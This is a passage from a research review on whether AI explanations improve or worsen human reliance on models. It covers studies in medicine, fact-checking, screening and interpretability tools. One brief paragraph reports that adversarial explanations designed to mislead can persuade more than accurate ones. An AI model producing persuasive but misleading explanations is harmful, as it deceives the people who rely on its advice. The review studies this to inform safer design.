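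Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw probabilities, such as 60% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when they came with probabilities (6.6 points, against 3.1), and Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating uncertainty does not solve the problem. But when the advice was wrong, students who saw explained probabilities still put more points on the correct diagnosis (11.6%) than students who saw a single explained recommendation (7.3%). The probabilities seem to have reduced the harm from wrong advice, although the explanation undid part of that benefit.

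In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
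|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants followed so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. With groups of this size, the standard error of the 4.6-point difference is roughly 3 points, so the result for wrong answers would be weak evidence on its own. Sources led participants to agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. On average across right and wrong answers, participants were correct 52.6% of the time with sources alone, 47.7% with an explanation alone and 44.5% with neither.

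Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong and supplied links, participants who opened at least one were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants could have used these contradictions to reject the answers, but they still followed 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so something else about the three questions may explain part of the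 difference.

Explanations changed participants' ratings far more than their behaviour. With an explanation, participants' rating of how well Theta had justified a wrong answer rose from 2.8 to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, but their agreement with wrong answers rose by only 4.6 percentage points.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions, whether those predictions were right or wrong. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers found no significant change in accuracy when people saw explanations. More persuasive wording had no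 clear effect on accuracy either, although exploratory analyses suggested that it made people somewhat worse at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct, which may have kept them more cautious than people who get no such feedback.

### Lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation on the same task. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and judged whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Everyone judged 12 images with and without the AI, whose prediction was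 right for ten of them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

| What people saw with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the regions that contributed | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

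Compared with a bare prediction, written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right (by 4.8 points) and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong (by 6.5 points). They had the highest overall accuracy because the AI was right five times out of six, but the differences in overall accuracy between formats were not statistically significant. By the earlier calculation, written explanations would lower average accuracy for any model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

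One network classified the image, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for that classification, so the texts did not describe how the first network had reached its diagnosis. In one case the first network misclassified an unusual mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by saying that the two halves of the mole did not match. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely invented clinical signs. More often, the texts cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see, which a person without training could not easily dispute.

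In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever came with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but without help the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did, which is better evidence for the role of expertise.

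Expertise did not fully protect the physicians. Some of them saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Among those who received written explanations, seeing the suggestion first raised by 19 points the share who were right only when the AI was right, the largest rise for any format. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes the study, reports that the effect of fluent explanations fades "sharply, though not completely, with clinical training".

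Khanna and colleagues' results suggest that better decision-makers are not necessarily safer when a model is wrong. Explanations of wrong advice lowered the scores of the quarter of students with the most accurate initial diagnoses by 10.0 points, against 2.6 for the least accurate quarter. Much of this difference must arise because the weakest students' scores had little room to fall, but an explanation can still do the most damage to people whose independent judgement is most valuable.

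### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

An explanation can also change which mistakes people make. In an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-impact projects, 228 people screened 48 proposals from a health challenge. A press account describes them all as experienced evaluators, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute counts 72 experts and 156 non-expert community members. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to advance or reject each proposal, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared the participants' decisions with those of an independent expert panel.

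Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions. Rationales made people more likely to follow the model, especially when it recommended rejection, but their decisions were no better than those of people who worked alone. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, rationales led people to advance fewer proposals that the panel would have rejected, but also to reject substantially more that the panel would have advanced.

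Whether that exchange is bad depends on what happens to the proposals next. If someone reviews the approved proposals again, a wrong approval takes up a second reviewer's time, whereas a wrong rejection is usually final. The panel's view is also a judgement, so some of the "wrong" rejections may have been defensible.

An earlier version of the paper, Lane's *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), emphasised a more encouraging result. Mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who engaged more deeply with certain recommendations to reject were more likely to override them, especially when given a rationale. The later version concludes that rationales suppress useful overrides. Both findings could be true if careful screeners used the rationale to find faults while others took it as a reason to stop checking.

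### The cost of checking

Researchers saw this pattern before chatbots were common. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied people working with an AI about as accurate as they were, so that the pair had a chance of outperforming either one alone. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, and the pair did no better than when the AI gave only its predictions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think harder, for instance by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. People then relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

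Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits, rather than simply deferring to it. In Bansal and colleagues' reading tasks, checking the explanation took about as much effort as answering the question. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge the calories in a meal from a photograph, and checking the AI's list of ingredients was about as hard as making the estimate. The explanations in both studies therefore gave people no new reason to check, because they didn't save effort.

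A simple inequality expresses the idea. Checking is worthwhile if

*q* × *c* × *v* > *k*,

where *q* is how likely the person thinks it is that the advice is wrong, *c* is the chance that a check would reveal and correct an error, *v* is the value of a correct answer and *k* is the effort of checking. Suppose that *q* is 0.2, *c* is 0.8 and a correct answer is worth 10 points. The expected benefit of checking is 1.6 points. If checking takes effort worth 3 points, the person does better to accept the advice unchecked. If an explanation reduces that effort to 1 point, it makes sense to check.

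But an explanation can also lower *q*. If a fluent text convinces the same person that the advice has only a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected benefit of checking falls to 0.4 points, and even the easier check no longer seems worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues focus on effort and reward and leave out trust. With trust added, their account can also explain why explanations sometimes increase overreliance, as they did for the people judging moles.

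Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance, which matches the earlier studies. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw suggestions alone. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

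Later work supports the point about payment. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave wrong AI advice to participants in five experiments with 3,132 people. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants followed the advice less and answered more accurately, but they were still much less willing to say they didn't know than people without access to AI. The experiments did not compare explained with unexplained answers.

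Mazes suit explanations unusually well because a route is much easier to follow than to find, and a wrong route runs into a wall. By contrast, an explanation of a medical diagnosis can cite real symptoms and still support the wrong disease. There is some evidence, however, that the benefit also appears outside mazes.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus, Lu Feng and Ayala Bloch, used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 60% for the model alone. When the model was wrong, participants with explanations still answered correctly 47.5% of the time, which is less than half but more than in any other group. A likely reason for this large effect is that an LSAT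 question contains what the reader needs to test the argument.

The paper's revision also shows that people can easily put too much trust in a finding about explanations. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox". In another part of the research, people recovered from 16.2% of the model's errors when they saw an explanation and from 37.5% when they saw the model's estimate of its own accuracy. In August 2026 the researchers changed the title and reported that differences in error recovery across the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (*p* = .055). They concluded in the revised abstract that no single kind of support works everywhere.

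Explanations also helped in a medical study, though the result is more ambiguous. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its standard output, which gave little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the explanations helped radiologists recognise the model's errors.

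Their figures on wrong advice do not support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of step-by-step advice and 30.6% of standard advice. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it worked step by step and in 75% otherwise. Radiologists also followed some correct diagnoses more often when they saw the steps. Step-by-step explanations had no significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong. The researchers note that this excludes the cases in which the advice differed most, and the advantage remained after a separate statistical adjustment for the model's errors.

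A third group of radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each. They followed the model's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete and discourage people from considering anything else.

### Explanations based on the model's workings

In most of these experiments, the explanation was an argument for an answer. Kim and colleagues say they do not assume their explanations describe how a model reached its answer. Findings about a model's internals are meant to describe that process, and three studies used explanations closer to this kind.

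In the skin experiment, adding heat maps to the AI's prediction changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, whether the AI was right or wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some were shown the entire model, a simple formula, and others were not. Seeing the formula did not make people follow its predictions more closely, but did make them worse at noticing when a prediction was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

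Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which participants read short biographies and an AI predicted whether each biography's subject was a teacher or a professor. The explanations highlighted words that influenced the prediction. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words were about gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they were about the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. An explanation can make people rely on a model less without helping them identify its wrong predictions.

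These studies suggest that fluent prose persuades people more than heat maps, formulas or highlighted words do. This may matter for natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions are more like the written explanations that misled lay people than like heat maps. The experiments so far have not tested how users respond to such descriptions.

### How far the experiments apply to ordinary use

Most participants had little to lose. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people rarely accept a suggested automatic reply when writing an important email to their boss. If people check more when the stakes are high, experiments with small payments will exaggerate overreliance. But experiments can also understate it, because participants know that someone is studying their decisions and usually have nothing else to do. An office worker who has seen a model give fifty good answers in a row may check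 the next one less carefully than a participant in Kim and colleagues' study, where half the answers were wrong.

Participants also lacked information that they would normally use. The physicians in the skin study saw a photograph but could not examine the patient or read a medical history, either of which might have exposed a wrong diagnosis. The radiologists worked from short written cases. Spitzer and colleagues call for field experiments before anyone assumes that their results hold in routine care.

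Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied a longer and more realistic task. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent favoured. Participants chose the method the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

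The trial shows that experienced people can defer heavily in realistic work. It can't show how much the agent's arguments contributed, because everyone received them, and it didn't measure overreliance, because neither option was wrong. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, 2026) varied the explanations given to 124 people on a subjective task, judging the political leaning of news. The odds that people changed their judgement were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. More detailed explanations may therefore be more influential even when nobody can say that the model is right.

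The explanations in all these studies were meant to support the model's answer, not to deceive. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which adversarial explanations, which are designed to mislead, could be more persuasive than accurate explanations or none. Studies of ordinary errors may therefore understate how well someone could use a model's explanations to deceive people.

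### When explanations help, harm or make no difference

Explanations are most likely to reduce overreliance when people have a reason to check them and can do so against information they already have, with less effort than solving the problem themselves. The harder mazes met these conditions, and the LSAT questions probably did too. Links to sources give people a similar way to check when they cannot verify the text itself.

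Even without these conditions, explanations can raise average accuracy, but the gain may not outweigh the harm from the added errors. In 1,000 judgements from the skin experiment, the AI would be right in about 833 and wrong in 167. Compared with a bare prediction, a written explanation would produce about 40 more correct judgements in the first group and 11 fewer in the second. This is a net benefit if all errors are equally harmful. If the 11 additional errors were each about four times as harmful as the 40 prevented, the explanation would do more harm than good.

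The risk that an explanation will lead people to follow a wrong model is greatest for those who cannot judge the explanation but would have been right on their own. Explanations tend to make little difference when checking them takes as much work as doing the task, or when people do not know how to use them.

Findings about a model's internals are an extreme case, because a patient or a loan applicant has no way to test them. Such a finding cannot make it easier for them to check for an error, but it can still make them think an error is less likely.

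## Why does an explanation feel like understanding?

People who can't check an explanation decide whether to believe it partly by whether they feel they understand it. Psychologists have studied that feeling for decades, mostly with household devices and brain scans rather than AI models. Several of their findings have held up in repeated tests, but one of the most famous largely has not.

### Zippers and the illusion of explanatory depth

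In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood 48 everyday things, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of every item. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

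People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence cannot fully explain the illusion. Other researchers have since found it in children and experts. The usual account is that trying to explain a zipper makes people notice gaps in what they know about zippers. That may be incomplete, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion.

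One likely source of the illusion is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how its parts do it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English uses the same words for both. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, people who use a chatbot every day know how to get good answers from it, and may mistake this for knowledge of how it produces them.

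A popular account of interpretability could strengthen the illusion of understanding by describing one real step of the mechanism. A reader who learns that Claude gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas can repeat this to a friend, but probably couldn't say how the model gets from Dallas to Texas or what the direct connection from Dallas to Austin contributes. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how scientists and others overrate what they know, suggests that the illusion may also grow when people believe an authority has given them a deep explanation, even though it is shallow.

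There is some evidence of the illusion with AI explanations. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people felt they understood a model after seeing its explanations, but did badly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. Prediction is a useful test of any explanation, because someone who understands why a model makes its decisions should be able to predict new ones.

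### Irrelevant neuroscience

Details that explain nothing can also produce a feeling of understanding. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and asked them to rate how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge the knowledge of others, only restated the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added statement that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. That statement does not explain why the mistake occurs.

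Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to experts.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that the effect exists. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the comparison of bad explanations five times. Combined with the original data, the results put the effect at 0.40 points on the seven-point scale. Bennett and McLaughlin's review of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people found a mild effect on people without training.

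The details are less settled. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In the classroom study, 887 German science students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge and liked the good explanation best without the neuroscience. This pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part. In an online study with 430 people and 18 different findings, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike Weisberg and colleagues, the researchers found no evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Average ratings also varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with only one or two examples can easily mislead.

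Reduction, which means explaining a thing by its smaller parts, seems a more likely cause than the extra length of the explanations. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review, reports that follow-up experiments ruled out both length and jargon. Väth and colleagues cite experiments in which, for several sciences, people preferred explanations that mentioned smaller parts, even irrelevant ones.

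Mechanistic interpretability is reductive by design, so its findings may benefit from the same preference. The phrase "researchers looked inside the model and found" is also a close equivalent of "brain scans indicate", and Kahn's article in Fortune and Amodei's essay both compared the research to brain imaging. But Weisberg and colleagues chose irrelevant neuroscience, whereas a finding about a circuit may be what a reader needs to know. Their experiments suggest that lay readers will often fail to tell relevant findings from irrelevant ones, but they are not evidence that interpretability findings are irrelevant.

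### Do pictures of the brain persuade?

Also in 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people found the reasoning in articles about brain research more convincing when a picture of a brain accompanied the text. Many other researchers repeated the claim, often in stronger terms than McCabe and Castel. Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the finding but had trouble replicating it.

Michael and colleagues repeated McCabe and Castel's third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with 1,971 people in total. Participants read a news article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a picture of brain activity. They rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. In the original experiment, the picture had raised agreement by 0.26 points. Combining the old and new data reduced the estimate to 0.07 points,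 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

Words about the brain therefore seem to persuade people more than pictures of it do. Hook and Farah (2013) reached a similar conclusion, according to Munoz's (2013) announcement of their study. But Michael and colleagues point out that the article in their experiments was already about brain scans. The text may have persuaded readers so much that adding a picture made little difference. A commentary from the American radio station KNKX (2013) cites work by Schweitzer and colleagues suggesting that brain images can still influence people when the images are prominent and there is no better way to judge the research.

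By analogy with the brain studies, a diagram of features and circuits would probably add little to an article that already says researchers can see inside a model. But the analogy has an important weakness, because published circuit diagrams have familiar labels such as "Texas" and "capital". Michael and colleagues suggest that pictures help people when they connect with something familiar, as a diagram of a bicycle pump does, and that a scan of the frontal lobes may mean no more to most readers than an ink blot. A circuit diagram is more like the bicycle pump diagram, so it could persuade more than a brain scan, and also teach more. The brain studies cannot show which would happen, since they measured agreement with an article, not whether people followed a model's advice.

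### Explanations without content

Some explanations have the form of an explanation but give no useful information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies", a reason that applied to everyone in the queue. They called such reasons "placebic", after the placebo. Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. The worry is that these explanations can still persuade people because they look informative.

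An account of a model's internals can easily become placebic, meaning that it sounds like an explanation but explains nothing, when its evidence is left out. "The model refused because its refusal feature was active" seems to give a cause. But if the feature got its name only because it tends to be active when the model refuses, the sentence adds little to the fact that the model refused. It becomes informative if researchers have shown that suppressing the feature stops the refusal, or have found what activated the feature. Readers may not notice that this information is missing, because people like explanations that add an empty label for what is being explained, according to research cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*.

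Accurate information can also be irrelevant to the question that matters. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers. The model's only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. It was right for 93.7% of candidates because nearly everyone passes. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for 94.8%.

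The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each, with the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. All participants saw the candidate's profile and were told that computer scientists at a prestigious university had made the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy. A third group saw the accuracy as well as charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of similar candidates.

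| | Two groups with less information | Group with the most information |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% | 89.3% |

People with the most information also rated their trust in the model higher than people with the least, with scores of 25.3 and 16.8 points. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender, and some participants praised it for having no racial or gender bias.

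Correll and colleagues describe the added information as accurate but irrelevant to fairness, though some of it was somewhat misleading. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man. The charts covered many characteristics, such as grades, which implied that the model used them. Part of the effect may therefore come from misleading selection, not just the amount of detail. The groups were also small, and with eight candidates per person, the overreliance figures rest on few decisions. The result still matters for accounts of interpretability because a company could publish a long, accurate list of features while omitting the one that decides whether its model is fair.

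More detail doesn't always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations of an agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation, although the agent was trustworthy. Explanations of why it chose one action over a particular alternative did better than the full ones. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complicated. If so, the effect of detail on trust may depend on whether people feel they have followed it.

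### Does the feeling of understanding create trust?

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind data scientists use to explain a model. One showed which factors had raised a patient's predicted risk of death, and another highlighted the part of a circuit board that a model had judged defective. Participants saw each chart twice, once by itself and once with an explanation of how to read it, written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction.

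The text raised felt understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26. The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that goes along with some intermediate variable and a remainder:

total effect on trust = *a* × *b* + *c*′

The text raised felt understanding by an estimated 0.351 points (*a*), and trust rose by an estimated 0.682 points with each additional point of felt understanding (*b*). Felt understanding therefore accounted for about 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. The remaining 0.016 points (*c*′) were too few to distinguish from zero. An earlier trial with 63 people and an older language model gave similar results.

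Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish a causal mechanism. They changed only the text and had no way to change felt understanding separately, so their results do not show that the text made people trust the predictions by making them feel that they understood. People who found the text reassuring may have given higher marks on both questions, or may have felt that they understood the model because they had come to trust it.

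The texts gave people other reasons for trust. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention any improvements in accuracy it knew of. The text for the circuit board reported that such highlights had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the tool, but it does not help anyone understand how the model works.

The study did not test whether the text helped people understand the charts better, and the time they spent gives a small reason to doubt that it did. Participants with the text stayed on a page only about 5% longer, a difference that could be due to chance, even though they had several more paragraphs to read. They may have skimmed the text, or read it and spent less time on the chart.

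### Showing people what a chatbot's activations predict

The charts in that study show which inputs mattered to a model. Very few studies have shown ordinary users information from a language model's activations. In one of them, *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built a display that predicts a chatbot's personality before anyone talks to it.

To make the predictions, the researchers first had a small Llama model answer questions under opposing instructions, for instance to be compassionate and to be detached. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction for empathy. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the program takes the activation *x* at the last token of the instructions and calculates

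score = (*x* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the direction for the trait. The score measures how far the activation points in that direction. The display shows the scores for eight pairs of traits, such as honest and sycophantic, as a ring with longer or shorter segments.

The researchers asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and talk to it for up to ten minutes. About half of them saw the ring. Afterwards, those who had seen it trusted their chatbot more (an average of 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13; *p* = .042), but they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They revised their instructions about as often as the others and ended up with similar chatbots. Yet they rated the ring as very helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to use it again (6.05).

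Karny and colleagues suggest that the ring made people more comfortable or less uncertain about how the system works. On this reading, people had learned something about their chatbot and reasonably trusted it more. A less benign reading is that the ring worked like trust junk, reassuring people because it looked like a view into the model, even though they felt no better able to predict what the model would do.

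Parts of the study fit each reading. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the ring that the chatbot did not prioritize them, and then received false information from it. The display correctly warned that person. But if many people had received useful warnings, they would probably have changed their instructions more than the comparison group did. The researchers reply that the task may have been too easy, since most reasonable instructions produce an acceptable support chatbot. In that case, the extra trust may have been deserved, even if people had no good reason for it.

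The trust effect is uncertain. The group with the ring had started with slightly higher trust, and its trust did not rise significantly more than the other group's (*p* = .44). Of the ten comparisons listed, only trust after the conversation reached the usual threshold for significance. If the ring had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The comparisons overlap, so this is only a rough guide.

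It is also unclear how far the ring deserved to be trusted. To check it, the researchers had another AI model write instructions with a set level of each trait, then measured how well the scores followed those levels. The levels accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. The check also compared the scores with the instructions, not with what the chatbot later said. The paper found that people misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, for example by expecting more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores showed, but this finding relies on the same scores, which may sometimes have been wrong.

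To help decide between the two readings, the researchers could show some users a ring from somebody else's chatbot. If trust rose just as much, the information in the ring would not be what reassured people.

### Letting people experiment on a model

A display that people only look at may be the least favourable case. Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens, their browser tool for trying out activation patching, with Transformer Explainer, a widely used interactive guide to the parts of a small language model. None of the 61 participants had a formal background in AI. Of these, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used the guide.

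Afterwards, everyone answered 13 questions about how language models produce text. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average, and users of the other tool got 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study therefore can't show whether either tool taught more, but it makes a substantial advantage for PatchLens unlikely. One question used a term that only the other tool taught, and excluding that question shrank the gap by about a quarter.

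PatchLens users rated their own ability to explain the material slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), but they answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). When the researchers converted the ratings to percentages, PatchLens users rated themselves above their scores on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. These results suggest an illusion of understanding, but only weakly, because the difference in ratings could easily be chance, most topics had only one question, and a rating of 3 out of 5 does not really mean that someone expects to get half the answers right.

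The tool did get people to experiment. Two thirds of PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one person in the other group. They also found the work less mentally demanding. That is good for a teaching tool, but it may have a drawback, because people tend to take a feeling of ease as a sign that something is familiar or true, as Michael and colleagues note in their discussion of images. The PatchLens researchers did not test whether this happened.

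Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in AI research. The students used the logit lens, which shows which words a model's intermediate states are closest to. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found behaviour that looked interesting. One of them tried a pattern of male and female job titles, and saw "steward" appear in the middle layers for "pilot" before the model settled on what was probably the start of "copilot". But the student was unsure how to draw any firm conclusion about the model in general.

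Some of the students finished less confident than they started. One, who had a background in computer science, wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues see this as a correction rather than a loss, because the students were making competent observations at the time. The people who had to explain a zipper reacted similarly. Other students became more confident. Those whose confidence fell had been the most confident at the start, and people who give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time anyway.

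The workshop also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such findings. Several students declined to give an opinion of the technique, or said they trusted it because of the people running the workshop rather than the technique's results. A newspaper reader has even less information and must usually rely on the reputation of the company or journalist.

Professionals have this problem too. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists who used tools for explaining models. According to Lincroft and colleagues, they trusted the output too much and applied it beyond what the methods could support. These were older tools that measure how much each input mattered, so the finding may not carry over to features and circuits. But the data scientists knew far more about machine learning than most managers who read that a model's reasoning is now visible.

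Lincroft and colleagues conclude that a tool should state the limits of a result alongside the result, since users will not connect an earlier warning with what they are looking at. They admit that PatchLens only partly does this. Their study did not measure whether people who had used the tool would rely on a chatbot more, less or more selectively.

### The missing experiment on news coverage

These experiments measured how satisfying an explanation was, whether people agreed with an article, or how they reacted to a display or a text about the model in front of them. None measured whether reading news about interpretability changes how far people rely on a model. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, mentions a suggestion that what people have seen in the media can influence how they perceive AI explanations. That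 makes an effect plausible but doesn't indicate its size or direction.

The closest evidence comes from lessons about how language models work. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru (2025), in which a short lesson on ChatGPT's mechanism and limits did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, but did make them ignore more of the correct ones. They also cite Clerc and colleagues (2026), who found that students became better at judging a model's answers after a two-hour workshop. The results may differ because of the lessons' length or content. A news article is usually shorter than either lesson, and an optimistic one does not dwell on a model's limits, so its effect could easily differ from both.

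A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an article claiming that scientists can now see why models make their decisions, the same article with its original qualifications, or an article on another subject. Everyone would then answer questions with advice from the same model. Comparing overreliance and underreliance between the groups would show whether the claim affects how people rely on the model, and whether the qualifications change that effect.

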